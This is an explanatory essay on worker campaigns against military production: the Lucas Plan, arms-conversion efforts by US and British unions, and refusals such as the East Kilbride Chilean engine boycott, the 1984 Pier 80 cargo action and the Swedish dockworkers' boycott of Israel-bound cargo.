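The Hobcart was a small vehicle that let children with spina bifida, a spinal condition that can prevent them from walking, move around by themselves. The designers built a prototype. According to Cooley, an Australian spina bifida association wanted to order 2,000, but Lucas declined because the cart did not fit its product range. The order would have been tiny for a company of Lucas's size.

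### Why Lucas refused

Lucas rejected the plan within about three months. Managers said that defence cuts had hardly affected the company, and they had some grounds for this. The government planned to cut about 10,000 aerospace jobs, or 4% of the workforce, over five years, and Lucas expected military orders worth around £200 million over the next decade. The company had little commercial reason to replace this work with dozens of unfamiliar products, many of which needed a large investment.

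The company also refused to recognise the committee because it cut across the company's agreements with individual unions. It offered to discuss the ideas through the existing consultation arrangements at each site, which would have split up the national plan the committee had been formed to create. Cooley thought the company was really worried about power shifting to the workers. Managers eventually debated the plan with the committee in a television studio, three years after its launch.

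No British law required Lucas to negotiate over what it made, and US employers have no such duty either. The committee would have had to make Lucas negotiate by other means, such as a strike, but support for the plan varied widely between sites. In Birmingham, managers said the products would take too long to provide work, and the local leaders of the main engineering union did not press them. Burnley, which had the strongest organisation, was the only site where the company took up a product.

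### Why the government and unions did not force the company

The committee next appealed to the government, which gave Lucas grants and tax relief and bought much of what it made. By then Benn had moved to the Department of Energy. His successor, Eric Varley, left most of the correspondence to two junior ministers, Gerald Kaufman and Les Huckfield, who told the stewards to use the recognised union channels.

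Huckfield set out the government's doubts in a paper for a Labour Party study group in May 1977. He called the plan a worthwhile initiative but thought a large move from military to civilian work would take about five years. Companies would have to find customers, often after years of heavy investment, and the new products must not put other workers out of a job. He also noted that defence exports earned about £850 million a year and depended on Britain's own forces buying the same equipment. These were serious objections to converting the whole company quickly, but not to trying two or three products.

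Ministers also had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Lucas. Britain's armed forces relied on domestic suppliers, and the company employed thousands of people in Labour constituencies. According to Thorne, the most senior civil servant at the Department of Industry joined the board of Lucas Industries in October 1976.

The committee made no progress through the recognised channels. The Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, encouraged it in November 1976. One of the unions at Lucas then complained that the federation was helping an unofficial body, and within three months the official responsible had apologised. The Confederation controlled access to ministers, but in April 1978 it said its constitution made no provision for recognising combine committees. Kaufman told Parliament that summer that the government would call a meeting of all three sides if the Confederation asked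 for one. The company, the ministers and the unions could therefore each say that somebody else had to act first.

Union leaders worried, reasonably, that if stewards from a dozen unions could negotiate with a company and with ministers on their own, nobody could be sure who spoke for the members, and an agreement with one group might undercut another. But the Confederation did not take over the proposals itself. When it met Lucas's managers in 1978, it mainly discussed job prospects and the company's restructuring. It also set up a working party, with some of the combine's members, to look for alternative work at sites that Lucas wanted to close.

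The government finally held a three-way meeting in February 1979, but it made little progress. Three months later the Conservatives won the general election. Margaret Thatcher's government opposed industrial subsidies and union power, so Lucas no longer had to worry about ministers pressing it to discuss the plan.

### Redundancies and Mike Cooley's dismissal

The stewards' first aim was to save jobs, and they had some success. Thorne calculates that only about 100 of the 2,000 redundancies Lucas threatened in the late 1970s took place. The plan had made the company's decisions a subject of national debate, which probably made large cuts more embarrassing. It's hard to say how many jobs the plan saved, because others were also putting pressure on the company. In May 1978 Lucas announced a new plant near Liverpool with about 500 skilled jobs, and the Confederation claimed some of the credit.

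The protection did not last, and Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981, saying he had spent too much time on union duties. No agreement protected his work on the plan, and Lucas had never recognised the committee. Other leading members also lost their jobs or left, and the committee gradually broke up. Also in 1981, Cooley received the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, and gave the money to the committee.

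### The London technology networks

Cooley soon had a chance to try the ideas with a sympathetic employer. In 1981 a left-wing Labour group won control of the Greater London Council, which set up an enterprise board to invest in local companies and made him the board's technology director. The board spent about £4 million on five "technology networks", workshops where members of the public could use machine tools and get help from engineers to develop a product. Two served parts of the city, and the others specialised in energy, transport and new technology.

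The networks removed one of the obstacles that had stopped the Lucas Plan, because no hostile manager could veto a design. But the networks still had trouble getting their designs manufactured and sold. One workshop designed controls that reduced the electricity used by the large refrigerators at the council's headquarters. According to Smith, the refrigerators' manufacturers didn't want the design because it would have cut their income from maintenance contracts. An electric bicycle found backers in Germany and Italy, but not in London. Other prototypes looked promising but needed more money than the board could provide.

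The energy network concluded that Londoners didn't mainly need new inventions. Equipment to make cold, damp homes warmer already existed, but tenants couldn't afford it and public bodies weren't paying for it. The network began to measure heat loss in homes and campaign with tenants for insulation. This helped people sooner than a new product would have, but it differed from the Lucas Plan's approach. The Conservative government abolished the council in 1986, and most of the networks closed or turned to ordinary business support.

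### Would the products have sold?

The standard history, Hilary Wainwright and Dave Elliott's *The Lucas Plan: A New Trade Unionism in the Making?* (1982), blames the company, the Labour government and the national unions. It draws on participants' recollections and is especially useful on how the committee worked. But Wainwright and Elliott were hardly neutral, since Elliott was one of the three people who had answered the committee's letter and Wainwright also did research for it.

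Grahame Thompson made the best case for the managers in a 1983 review for *Marxism Today*, a magazine that might have been expected to side with the stewards. He argued that a product can work and be useful without earning enough to cover the cost of making it. He thought the committee had proposed far too many products and should have concentrated on a few that it could sell. McLoughlin largely agrees that the stewards underestimated how successful Lucas was as a military contractor and did not show where the new markets would come from.

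The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee (1976) saw part of this problem, acknowledging at the start of the plan that different production methods would suit some of the products better, even though the ideas came from aerospace technology. Making aircraft parts involves small batches, high precision and high costs, while a cheap cart or a household heater needs a different kind of factory and sales force. The stewards expected the state to be the main customer for much of the list, as it already was for weapons. The comparison was reasonable, since Lucas's military products didn't face an ordinary consumer market either, but relying on the state made the plan depend on spending decisions that neither the stewards nor the company controlled.

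Later demand for heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid engines shows that the workers had a good sense of what people would eventually want. But Lucas could still have lost a great deal of money by entering those markets in 1976, 20 years early. Thorne accepts that the renewable technologies would almost certainly have developed without the plan. The strongest criticism of Lucas is that it refused to find out whether the products could make money. A trial of the most promising ones would have cost little compared with its military work and would have tested the managers' opinion as well as the stewards'.

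Smith sees the plan as an early attempt to let ordinary people shape technology, and is less interested in whether the products would have sold. He traces its influence on research into how workers can help design the computer systems they use. Companies adopted some methods from this research because they made machines easier to use, but dropped the idea that workers should share control of what the machines were for.

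The plan also had less support inside the company than its reputation suggests. Thorne found that women, most of whom worked in the offices, rarely came to the committee's meetings, and that senior, skilled staff were much keener than junior ones. Jim Brown, a personnel officer at the Bradford site, recalled that the people who wound tiny electric motors there didn't know what the motors were for. When he showed them a film from an American customer, many were disgusted to learn that the motors went into cruise missiles. The committee might have won more support for different products if it had first made sure everyone knew what the existing ones were used for.

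### The GKN factory near Florence

Workers at a GKN car-parts factory in Campi Bisenzio, near Florence, took up a similar idea after the company dismissed more than 400 of them by email in July 2021. GKN was then owned by the British investment company Melrose. The workers occupied the plant, and a court blocked the first round of dismissals because the company had not properly consulted the union. With help from researchers and climate campaigners, the factory collective drew up plans to make cargo bicycles and solar panels there and formed a cooperative to carry them out.

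The Lucas stewards had asked an employer that was still in business to change its products. The Florence workers' employer wanted to leave, so they tried to become the owners. This removed the need to persuade management, but they had to find capital, a site and customers. Supporters pledged more than €1 million for shares in the cooperative, which was a small sum for restarting a factory, though large for a public appeal.

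## How defence unions weigh weapons jobs against conversion

The Lucas stewards answered only to workers at one company. A national union with members in weapons plants has a harder choice. Those members expect it to protect jobs that depend on military orders, but its other members may want the government to spend the money on hospitals or may object to how an army uses the weapons. The members outside the plants can be a large majority. The International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers, the biggest union in the US arms industry, estimates that only about 10% of its 600,000 members work in defence (Barnes 2026, *Labor of the US Military-Industrial Complex*).

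Economic conversion is the planned move of a weapons plant and its workforce to civilian products. If it worked, the union would not have to make this choice. Several unions have campaigned for it, with little success.

### Reuther, Winpisinger and the conversion bills

Walter Reuther, who led the 1945 strike at General Motors, first promoted conversion from civilian to military production. In December 1940 he proposed using spare capacity in car plants to build 500 military aircraft a day. By 1969, as president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), he wanted a plan to convert the factories that supplied the Vietnam War to civilian work. He told a Senate committee that contractors should pay a quarter of their after-tax military profits into a trust fund, which would help them develop civilian products and support workers who lost their jobs. Reuther died the next year, and Congress did not adopt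 the idea.

William Winpisinger, a Navy veteran who led the Machinists from 1977 to 1989, supported conversion. Charlie Williams, a union official, explained the union's reasoning in a 1981 speech in St Louis, published in Southern Exposure as *Economic Extortion* (1982). He said that when the Pentagon cancelled a contract, it compensated the company, but the workers got no retraining or severance pay. Higher military spending hadn't protected them either. At McDonnell Douglas in St Louis, the union's membership fell from 24,000 in 1970 to about 11,000, although the company's main military contracts doubled in value between 1975 and 1978.

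Some of the union's other figures were much weaker. Williams claimed that the $100 billion for the MX nuclear missile could instead pay for six civilian programmes, from railways to solar energy, and end unemployment. His figures for the six add up to 18.3 million jobs, or about $5,500 per job, which is less than a year's full-time pay at the minimum wage.

Winpisinger also had to reassure his own members. After the union's newspaper ran a series on overcharging by military contractors, he answered letters about it by insisting that aerospace workers were "not the culprits" (The Machinist, 1985). Lockheed's chairman wrote to complain too.

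Supporters of conversion in Congress tried to make companies plan for it. *Oceans of Work* (Schofield, 2007) recounts that they drew on Seymour Melman, an American academic who thought every major arms manufacturer should prepare a detailed plan for each site in consultation with its workforce. Senator George McGovern introduced a conversion bill in 1963, and Representative Ted Weiss of New York sponsored others from the late 1970s. Weiss wanted large military plants to have committees of managers, workers and local residents to plan other uses for them. Congress never passed his bill. In 1990 it provided $200 million for retraining and help to affected communities, but it did not require the committees.

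The Pentagon preferred to help towns attract new employers. The Los Angeles Times' *Economic Conversion* quotes a Pentagon official who called conversion "a splendid theory" with one problem: "It doesn't work." A Pentagon study asked 12 leading advocates to name any product then being made that had come from conversion, and it found none. The Pentagon was not a neutral judge, but the advocates had a strong incentive to name an example.

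### What the jobs figures leave out

The usual economic argument for conversion is that civilian spending creates more jobs than military spending. Barnes cites the economist Heidi Peltier's calculation that $1 million creates about seven jobs in the military sector, compared with ten in clean energy or infrastructure and more in health care and education.

Economists normally make such estimates with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. They start with an order for, say, a ship and work out how much the shipyard spends on wages, steel and electronics. They then do the same for the steelmaker and its suppliers, and add up the jobs along the chain. Military spending creates fewer jobs partly because more of the money goes on machinery and specialised software.

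By Peltier's figures, moving $100 million from weapons to clean energy would eliminate about 700 jobs and create 1,000. But these are national averages, so all 700 losses could be in one town and the new jobs hundreds of miles away. The totals also don't show whether a missile inspector could do the new work or what it would pay. Spending on health care and education creates more jobs per dollar partly because many of those jobs pay less.

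The government also has to spend the savings. Schofield describes a British study that modelled halving military spending between 1992 and 2000. If the government simply cut the budget, national output fell by 3.5% and unemployment rose by half a million. If it spent the same money on other public programmes, output grew by an extra 1.8% and unemployment fell by half a million. A defence union therefore takes a serious risk if it accepts cuts before the government has committed to the replacement spending.

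### What successful conversions had in common

The most successful conversion followed the Second World War. Britain had to find civilian work for about 3.25 million arms workers and 3.5 million members of the armed forces, and it reached full employment by 1947. Most companies returned to products they had made before the war and could bring their old tools out of storage. Households also had wartime savings and wanted to buy civilian goods.

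Cold War contractors such as Lockheed had much less civilian experience to return to. They were used to meeting elaborate military specifications for a customer that covered rising costs. In the 1970s Boeing's helicopter division built streetcars for Boston and San Francisco, which broke down so often that Boston refused the last 40. The engineers had the technical skills but were new to making a vehicle that had to run cheaply all day with ordinary maintenance.

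Closed military bases did much better in or near large cities, where businesses, colleges and airports wanted the buildings, than in remote areas. Successful conversions had customers ready to pay and used skills or buildings that needed little alteration. A union could look for these conditions before asking members to support a conversion plan. If the conditions are missing, negotiating retraining, moving costs and protected pensions would probably help members more than designing a new product for the plant.

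### The UAW's ceasefire call

On 1 December 2023 the UAW became the largest US union to call for a ceasefire in Gaza. It also set up a working group to study both its economic ties to the conflict and a "just transition" for workers from war to peace. UAW Labor for Palestine, a group of members, wanted the union to go further and help stop arms shipments to Israel.

This was contentious because the union's members include both tens of thousands of university employees, many of whom supported the campus protests, and people who build tanks and design submarines for General Dynamics. The ceasefire call required nothing of the arms workers, but a ban on shipments could have put some of them out of work. They could reasonably object to colleagues whose jobs were not at risk making that decision for them. Supporters of a ban could reply that the people most affected by the weapons have no vote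 in the union.

### The 2025 strike at Boeing in St Louis

The St Louis plants that Williams spoke about now belong to Boeing, and their workers went on strike on 4 August 2025. About 3,200 Machinists at three sites build F-15 and F/A-18 fighters, drones and missile systems. Barnes reports that some had watched coworkers pack rush orders of munitions for Israel, that entry-level pay was as low as $17 an hour, and that some members relied on food banks.

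The union's demands concerned pay and benefits. Workers originally sought raises of 45% over four years, according to People's World's *Machinists at Boeing St. Louis-area plants back at work*. The union also pressed for a better retirement plan, and for a $10,000 bonus because Boeing's Seattle-area workers had received $12,000 after their own strike. It did not ask Boeing to change its products or stop supplying any army, and US law would not have let it insist on either.

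Members rejected four offers before 68% voted for the fifth on 13 November (Rivas, *Boeing strike in St. Louis ends after union approves new contract*, 2025). It provided average raises totalling 24% over five years and a $6,000 bonus (Bloomberg Government, *Boeing Union Accepts Contract Offer, Ending 102-Day Strike*, 2025). Boeing did not agree to the retirement plan. The union said its members were ready to return to "building the world's most advanced military aircraft" (American Machinist, *Boeing Defense Workers Approve Five-Year Deal*, 2025).

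The same union had campaigned for conversion under Winpisinger. But a worker on $17 an hour can hardly afford to give up part of a raise to make a different product, and public criticism of the aircraft might have lost the strikers support in Congress, where several senators were pressing Boeing to settle.

### The Barrow shipyard

Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, depends on one shipyard. In 1980 the British government decided to buy Trident nuclear missiles, and the yard, later called VSEL, was to build the four submarines that carry them. Some trade unionists at the yard worried about relying on a single contract that a new government might cancel, so in 1984 they formed the Barrow Alternative Employment Committee. They accepted that the yard would keep doing some military work but wanted it to develop civilian products too.

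The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) paid for a researcher, Steven Schofield, and Bradford University gave him an academic base. Managers at VSEL refused to assess his ideas or let him visit the yard. His first *Oceans of Work* report, published in 1987, proposed wave power, offshore wind turbines and tidal barriers, along with a government-funded marine technology centre. The company had designed a wave-power machine in the 1970s but dropped it, and a Norwegian firm later built a similar one. VSEL's chief executive called the report "mischievous" and said that commercial shipbuilding in Britain was in terminal decline.

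Trade Union CND's *Barrow Alternatives One Year On* (1986) admitted that many workers were also suspicious of plans for civilian production when the national economy was so weak. The committee had put its case to every union branch at the yard, but the main engineering union voted 61 to 59 that April to leave CND.

When the Trident work ended, the yard did not have enough orders to replace it. Employment fell from about 12,000 in 1987 to just over 3,000 in 2006. Schofield attributes this to the dependence the committee had warned about. GMB, a general union with members at the yard, blames the gap between submarine orders and wants the government never to allow another. The yard has since recovered by building new submarines, and Naval Shipbuilding's *Barrow Shipyard* (2023) forecast that it would have 12,500 workers by the end of that year.

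The recovery supports GMB's view that steady orders can sustain the town, but it came decades too late for most of those who lost their jobs. As with the Lucas Plan, demand for some of the ideas came later. Large wind farms now stand off Barrow's coast, though VSEL might not have made the turbines at a profit. Schofield himself had given up on converting the yard by 2007. He thought disarmament would end all the yard's submarine work, and he wanted the government to attract new industries and civil service jobs to Barrow instead.

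### How British unions voted in 2022 and 2025

In 2017 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, adopted a policy of moving defence jobs into other industries. The GMB union asked it to drop that policy in October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In its motion, published by the TUC, GMB argued that cuts to defence manufacturing had hindered Britain's ability to help Ukraine. It added that up to 36p of every pound spent on defence manufacturing returns to the government in tax. Civilian manufacturing also generates tax, so this figure alone doesn't favour weapons. The motion passed by 2,556,000 votes to 2,469,000, according to the Morning Star's *TUC narrowly votes to back higher military spending*.

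The University and College Union (UCU) got that decision reversed in September 2025. Its motion, the TUC's *Motion 37 Wages not weapons*, ended the federation's support for immediate increases in defence spending and put public services first. It also condemned Britain's part in the F-35 fighter programme because Israel used the aircraft in Gaza. The motion passed by 2,871,000 votes to 2,291,000, CND's *Wages not weapons* reported.

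These were card votes, in which each union casts votes in proportion to its membership, so they don't show how individual members felt. The three main unions in the defence industry all opposed the 2025 motion:

- GMB's delegate said defence provided "skilled work" and "decent wages" and that he had not come to argue for putting other unions' members out of work, according to Jarvis of the website Left Foot Forward.
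- Unite, a large general union, argued along with GMB that the motion was divisive and an attack on their members' jobs, as even the hostile account in Anti-Capitalist Resistance's *Wages not weapons?* makes clear.
- Prospect represents engineers, managers and civil servants. Its general secretary, Mike Clancy, said it was "proud to be a defence union", according to LabourList's *TUC Congress* (2025).

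Novara Media's *Are Unions Finally Changing Their Relationship With the Arms Trade?* suggested that GMB, Unite and Prospect each had reason to fear losing defence workers to a rival union if they stopped supporting arms spending. Most of the unions that backed the TUC policy had few members in arms factories, so few of their own members' jobs were at risk. TUC policy doesn't bind individual unions, so the three could go on campaigning for military orders.

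### The case that defence work is ethical work

Unions that support defence work cite security as well as jobs. They argue that a country under attack needs weapons and workers to make them. On this view, a worker who assembles air-defence missiles for Ukraine protects civilians as directly as a nurse protects patients, and a union that helped to close the plant would leave those civilians less safe. Nigel Warn, a former dockyard worker, told the 2022 congress that "murderous dictators are on the march", according to GMB's *Unions back increased defence spending* (2022).

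There is also a democratic argument against unions blocking rearmament. In a speech published by Prospect, Clancy said that many citizens agreed with the government's decision to rearm. Voters who dislike a government's defence policy can remove the government, but they can't remove a union that blocks the policy. Wellington and Winter's objection to teachers' unions also applies here, more strongly to a union that tries to stop military production than to one that only represents the workers doing it.

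Opponents answer that unions can't ignore what happens to the weapons. "It is not good enough for us to say jobs first," UCU's general secretary, Jo Grady, told the 2025 congress. In the 2022 debate, a teachers' union delegate objected to arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen.

The same weapon can go to very different customers, which creates a difficulty for both sides. Britain has supplied Storm Shadow cruise missiles to both Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Refusing to build them because of Yemen also means withholding them from Ukraine, and workers who build them for Ukraine have no say over the next export order. The ethical case for defence work is strong for weapons that a democracy needs to defend itself or an ally under attack, but much weaker for exports to governments that bomb civilians. A union that accepts the case for defence work could still press for stricter export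 controls, which would address the worst uses without closing the plant.

### Unite's position on defence and DeepMind

Unite opposed the 2025 motion, but it is one of the two unions seeking to represent the Google DeepMind staff who want the company to end its military contracts. The other, the Communication Workers Union, voted for the motion.

Unite's two positions are consistent if its principle is that members should decide what to campaign for at their own workplace. Its general secretary, Sharon Graham, made a similar argument in early 2024, saying that a union could show solidarity with Palestinian workers and still refuse to support campaigns that targeted its members' workplaces without their agreement. The DeepMind staff are making demands of their own employer, so supporting them fits that principle.

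The two positions conflict as policy on military work, though. British factories make parts for every F-35, including those that Israel flies, and Unite has members in some of those factories. It therefore defends jobs that help to equip the Israeli military while representing DeepMind staff who want their employer to stop supplying it. They can reasonably expect Unite to argue for their demands at Google, but probably not to campaign against military AI at the arms companies where its other members work.

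## When dockworkers, factory workers and scientists refuse the work

A union can oppose arms sales at its congress while its members keep making and loading the weapons. Some workers have instead refused a specific task, such as repairing an engine, unloading a ship or accepting a research grant. The longest refusal held up military equipment for about four years, but others lasted a few days and did not stop anything.

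### The Chilean engines at East Kilbride

On 11 September 1973, Chilean air force jets bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during the coup that brought General Augusto Pinochet to power. The jets were British-built Hawker Hunters, and a Rolls-Royce factory at East Kilbride, near Glasgow, overhauled their engines. Three days later the factory's shop stewards passed a motion condemning the coup. A Communist proposed it and a steward with right-wing views seconded it, according to Jones's *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* (2014).

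The motion became a boycott when Bob Fulton, a steward and church elder, refused on Christian grounds to work on a Chilean engine. By March 1974 the works committee had told the government that nobody at the plant would touch the engines. The factory had about 3,000 workers and everyone on the shop floor belonged to a union, so managers had no one else to do the work. They warned that Rolls-Royce might face a lawsuit and lose orders, but they didn't discipline anyone or cut anyone's pay.

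The engineering union's executive endorsed the boycott in May but reversed itself in September after lobbying by Rolls-Royce and the Labour government. It ordered its East Kilbride members to finish the overhauls, and stewards who disobeyed could have lost their union credentials. Many workers still refused. Others reassembled the engines with the bolts loose, packed them in crates without rust protection and left them in the yard. They painted "Chile" on the crates so that no lorry driver would take one by mistake.

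The engines disappeared from the factory overnight in 1978, according to The Herald. For decades the workers didn't know whether they had achieved anything. Documentary maker Felipe Bustos Sierra later traced one of the engines to a Chilean scrapyard, according to Culture Matters' *Nae Pasaran*, named after his film. In 2015 Chile gave three of the workers its highest honour for foreign civilians.

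Supporters say the boycott had a large effect. Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) gives its estimate in the title, and Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) says the workers grounded most of the air force. A Hawker Hunter has only one engine, so the crated engines in the yard could directly ground only that many jets. Any larger effect must have come from the rest of the fleet, whose engines also wore out and needed an overhaul. Jacobin describes East Kilbride as the only plant in the world that serviced them, which would make this plausible. But Jones cites a 1974 press report that a Rolls-Royce subsidiary in Brazil might take over the work. The boycott probably weakened the air force, but by how much is uncertain.

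The refusal also cost Britain very little. The service contract was worth £70,000 a year, and in May 1974 the prime minister recommended that Rolls-Royce give notice to end it. Chile had also ordered about £50 million of naval work, including two frigates and two submarines from shipyards on the Clyde. The cabinet insisted on honouring those contracts, partly because Chile supplied 30% of Britain's imported copper, and Chile received the ships. Shipyard workers who refused that work would have put years of employment at risk.

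### South African cargo at Pier 80

The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) represents dockworkers on the US West Coast. In 1978 a member found US military supplies for Chile on a San Francisco pier, and the union refused to load them. *Scrap Iron Becomes Bullets* (2025), published by LAWCHA, an association of labour historians, calls the boycott successful. That means the union kept the cargo off the ship. Chile may still have received the supplies, since the US government had other ways to send them.

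The union's best-known refusal began on 24 November 1984, when the Dutch ship Nedlloyd Kimberley docked at Pier 80 in San Francisco. *No Justice, No Ships Get Loaded* describes how dockworkers left the ship's South African car parts, steel and wine on board for eleven days but unloaded everything else, while hundreds of people demonstrated at the pier. About 300 dockworkers took part, according to Bolshevik Tendency's *Class Struggle on the Waterfront* (2024), a partisan account.

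*Bay Area Free South Africa Labor Committee* (Bacon, 2008) reports that about 20 activists organised the action. In October, Militant Longshoreman (1984), one of the union's dissident newsletters, had printed a motion to refuse the next ship from the same line that carried South African cargo. When the Kimberley arrived, each crew sent to the ship refused the work, according to People's World. The legal risk was serious, because the Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that a union could owe damages for a political boycott. LaborNet's *Keeping the ILWU Legacy Alive!* notes that the refusal ended after a federal court declared it illegal. The cargo was unloaded.

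The dockworkers' refusal delayed some wine and steel by eleven days, which did the South African economy no harm, so it mattered mainly as publicity. Heyman (1998) recalls in *The ILWU Defends Its Proud Tradition* that Nelson Mandela, speaking in Oakland in 1990, credited it with reviving the American anti-apartheid movement. That may overstate its influence, since Mandela was thanking a local audience and Heyman had helped to organise the refusal. Protesters had also begun a sit-in campaign at the South African embassy in Washington three days before the ship docked, so the dockworkers were not the only cause of the revival. But they acted before the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, was willing to endorse the movement, according to Lazare (2023) in *This Union Is Famous for Opposing South African Apartheid*.

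Two other protests against the same shipping line show how much depended on the dockworkers. In 1977 demonstrators blocked a Nedlloyd ship in San Francisco, and the dockworkers stayed away for one shift. They went to work after an arbitrator ruled that the demonstration was not a legitimate picket line under their contract, according to Bolshevik Tendency's *Memories of the 1984 Longshore Boycott* (2024). In March 1986 about 150 protesters blocked Pier 80 when another Nedlloyd ship arrived with South African goods. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986) reported that police arrested 57 of them and the dockworkers began unloading.

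### Arms for Israel in Mediterranean ports

In June 2025 dockworkers at Marseille-Fos, in southern France, refused to load a container of metal links for machine-gun ammunition onto a ship bound for Haifa. Journalists had revealed the shipment, and the dockworkers' union found the container and set it aside. The dockworkers loaded the civilian cargo, and the ship left for Genoa without the links. The French government said that Israeli companies would use such parts only in products for re-export.

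A refusal at one port often just diverts the ship to another. In November 2024 Spain refused entry to the Maersk Denver, a container ship that campaigners said was carrying military cargo to Israel, and the ship called instead at Tangier, across the Strait of Gibraltar. A union at a single port is unlikely to achieve more than a government that controls every port in the country.

Shippers can reroute cargo that one port refuses, so dockworkers at different ports have tried acting together. In July 2025 the union at Piraeus, in Greece, refused to handle containers of steel for Israel that it said was for military use. Dockworkers in Genoa, who had refused to load equipment for Saudi Arabia in 2019 because of the war in Yemen, then threatened to strike if the containers came there. Italian unions said the shipping company decided to send the steel back to Asia. In February 2026 unions at Genoa,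 Piraeus and other Mediterranean ports held a joint day of strikes and protests against arms shipments. This coordination makes rerouting slower and more expensive, but it doesn't stop arms that travel by air.

### The Swedish boycott and Erik Helgeson

In December 2024, members of the Swedish Dockworkers' Union voted by 68% for a six-day boycott of military cargo to and from Israel, according to Workers in Palestine's *Sweden* (2025). The employers objected that the boycott would break the union contract's peace obligation, which works like a no-strike clause. The union asked the Labour Court to decide before the boycott began.

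The court allowed the boycott on 3 February 2025 because it would have so little effect (Arbetsdomstolen, *Beslut nr 3/25*, 2025). The union had argued that the boycott would probably stop no shipments. Dockworkers can't see inside sealed containers, and in months of searching the union had found no shipment that the boycott would cover. Sweden exported 17.6 million kronor of military equipment to Israel in 2023, about 0.1% of its arms exports, and the union thought most of the trade went by air. The employers said that customers could quickly send goods through other ports, and that the Swedish ports would lose business.

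The court relied on a 1980 case in which Swedish unions had boycotted transport to and from Chile for a week. Under that ruling, unions bound by a contract may take political action as a protest, but they may not permanently limit whom an employer does business with. In 2022 the court had stopped the same dockworkers from boycotting Russian ships for three and a half weeks, because the boycott would probably have driven customers away. A Swedish union can therefore get this kind of boycott approved most easily by showing that it will have little effect on the employer's business.

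Gothenburg RoRo Terminal dismissed Erik Helgeson, the union's vice-chair, who had spoken for the boycott, even though the boycott was permitted. He had worked at the port of Gothenburg for 20 years. The company suspended him around the day of the ruling and called him a security risk. It also reported him to the police, who dropped the matter at once, according to Arbetet's *Kommunen borde häva avtalet i Göteborgs hamn efter Erik Helgeson-konflikten* (2026), an opinion piece that supports him. The company gave him formal notice of dismissal on 21 March.

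The union sued to have the dismissal annulled and lost because it filed too late, according to Arbetsdomstolen's *Dom nr 97/25* (2025). On 2 May the union gave notice to end its own collective agreement, which contained the procedure for negotiating disputes. The agreement expired on 9 May, which started a two-week limit for going to court. The two sides had arranged to discuss the case on 26 May, three days after the limit ran out, and the union did not sue until 5 June. One of the court's seven members dissented, arguing that the employers had in effect agreed to an extension by accepting the later meeting. Helgeson's employment ended on the day of the judgment, 17 December 2025.

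The court has not decided whether the company had good reason to dismiss Erik Helgeson. Henriksson reports in *Konspiration mot Erik Helgeson* that the union is still pursuing other claims and alleges that the company had planned to get rid of him since 2023. Three UN human rights experts told the company and the Swedish government that the dismissal appeared to be a reprisal. In autumn 2026 the union lost another case, over a neighbouring terminal's refusal to let Helgeson in to meet members. Edlund reported in *AD* that the court found it unclear whether the union had formally told the terminal about his role, and ordered the union to pay 512,000 kronor in costs.

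### Scientists and engineers without a union

Scientists who refuse military work have mostly acted without a union. On 4 March 1969, students and professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called for a one-day halt to research so that people could discuss its misuse. About 50 faculty members signed a statement asking scientists to turn from military technology to social and environmental problems. Much of the institute kept working that day. After larger protests that autumn, MIT decided to separate from its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The laboratory became an independent company in 1973 and continued the missile work.

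In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled black people's movements. They formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and asked the company to leave South Africa. When it didn't, they called for a boycott of its products. Polaroid stopped direct sales to the South African government in 1971 but kept selling through a local distributor. It also fired Hunter. In 1977 a newspaper revealed that the distributor had secretly kept supplying the government, and Polaroid ended its business there.

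The largest refusal by scientists concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme, which they considered unworkable and likely to speed up the arms race. By mid-1986 about 6,500 scientists and graduate students had signed, including more than half the professors in the 20 leading physics departments. The programme still received more research proposals than it could fund, and most of its money went to weapons laboratories and military contractors, so the pledge did more to undermine the claim that scientists supported the plan than to hold up the research.

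Without a union, these groups were not bound by a no-strike clause, and no union executive could order them back to work. They could also recruit across many employers, as the physicists did. But a pledge bound only those who signed it, so anyone else could take the grant. Nobody could negotiate an enforceable contract with MIT or Polaroid on the group's behalf. The risk was also uneven, since a tenured physicist gave up only a possible source of money, while Hunter lost her job and had no union contract under which to challenge the dismissal. Google employees later faced similar limits when they petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

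### What made a refusal effective

| Refusal | People | Length | Main risk | Goods, contract or funding | The workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Kilbride engines | Plant of about 3,000 | About 4 years | Lost orders, union discipline | Engines held until 1978 | No penalties from the company |
| San Francisco cargo, 1984 | About 300 | 11 days | Damages, court order | Unloaded after the injunction | Ordered back to work |
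| Swedish boycott | National union | 6 days planned | Breach of contract | Union expected to stop little or nothing | Vice-chair lost his job |
| MIT stoppage | About 50 professors, plus students | 1 day | Small | Missile work moved to a separate company | Mostly unaffected |
| Polaroid campaign | Small group | 1970–77 | Dismissal | Company left South Africa | Hunter fired |
| Star Wars pledge | About 6,500 | Open-ended | Lost grants | Others took the money | Gave up possible funding |

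The workers at East Kilbride and Pier 80 controlled a step that the goods had to pass through. Both groups were hard to replace, because the factory employed only union members on the shop floor and the West Coast employers relied on the ILWU for dock labour. The physicists were more numerous and had more prestige, but they controlled no such step. This suggests that whether a refusal succeeds depends less on how many people join than on whether anyone else can do the work.

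Workers who maintain a system have more leverage in a long refusal than those who handle a single delivery. A ship needs unloading once, so the owner can wait or send it elsewhere. Jet engines need regular overhauls, and every month without one leaves more aircraft unfit to fly.

Public support helps people keep refusing, but it doesn't replace control over the work. The demonstrators at Pier 80 in 1986 had support and still couldn't keep the cargo on board once the dockworkers agreed to unload it. Polaroid is a partial exception, since the campaigners stopped no work. They could damage a consumer brand, however, and South Africa was a small market that the company could afford to leave. A missile manufacturer doesn't sell to consumers, so campaigners couldn't threaten its sales in the same way.

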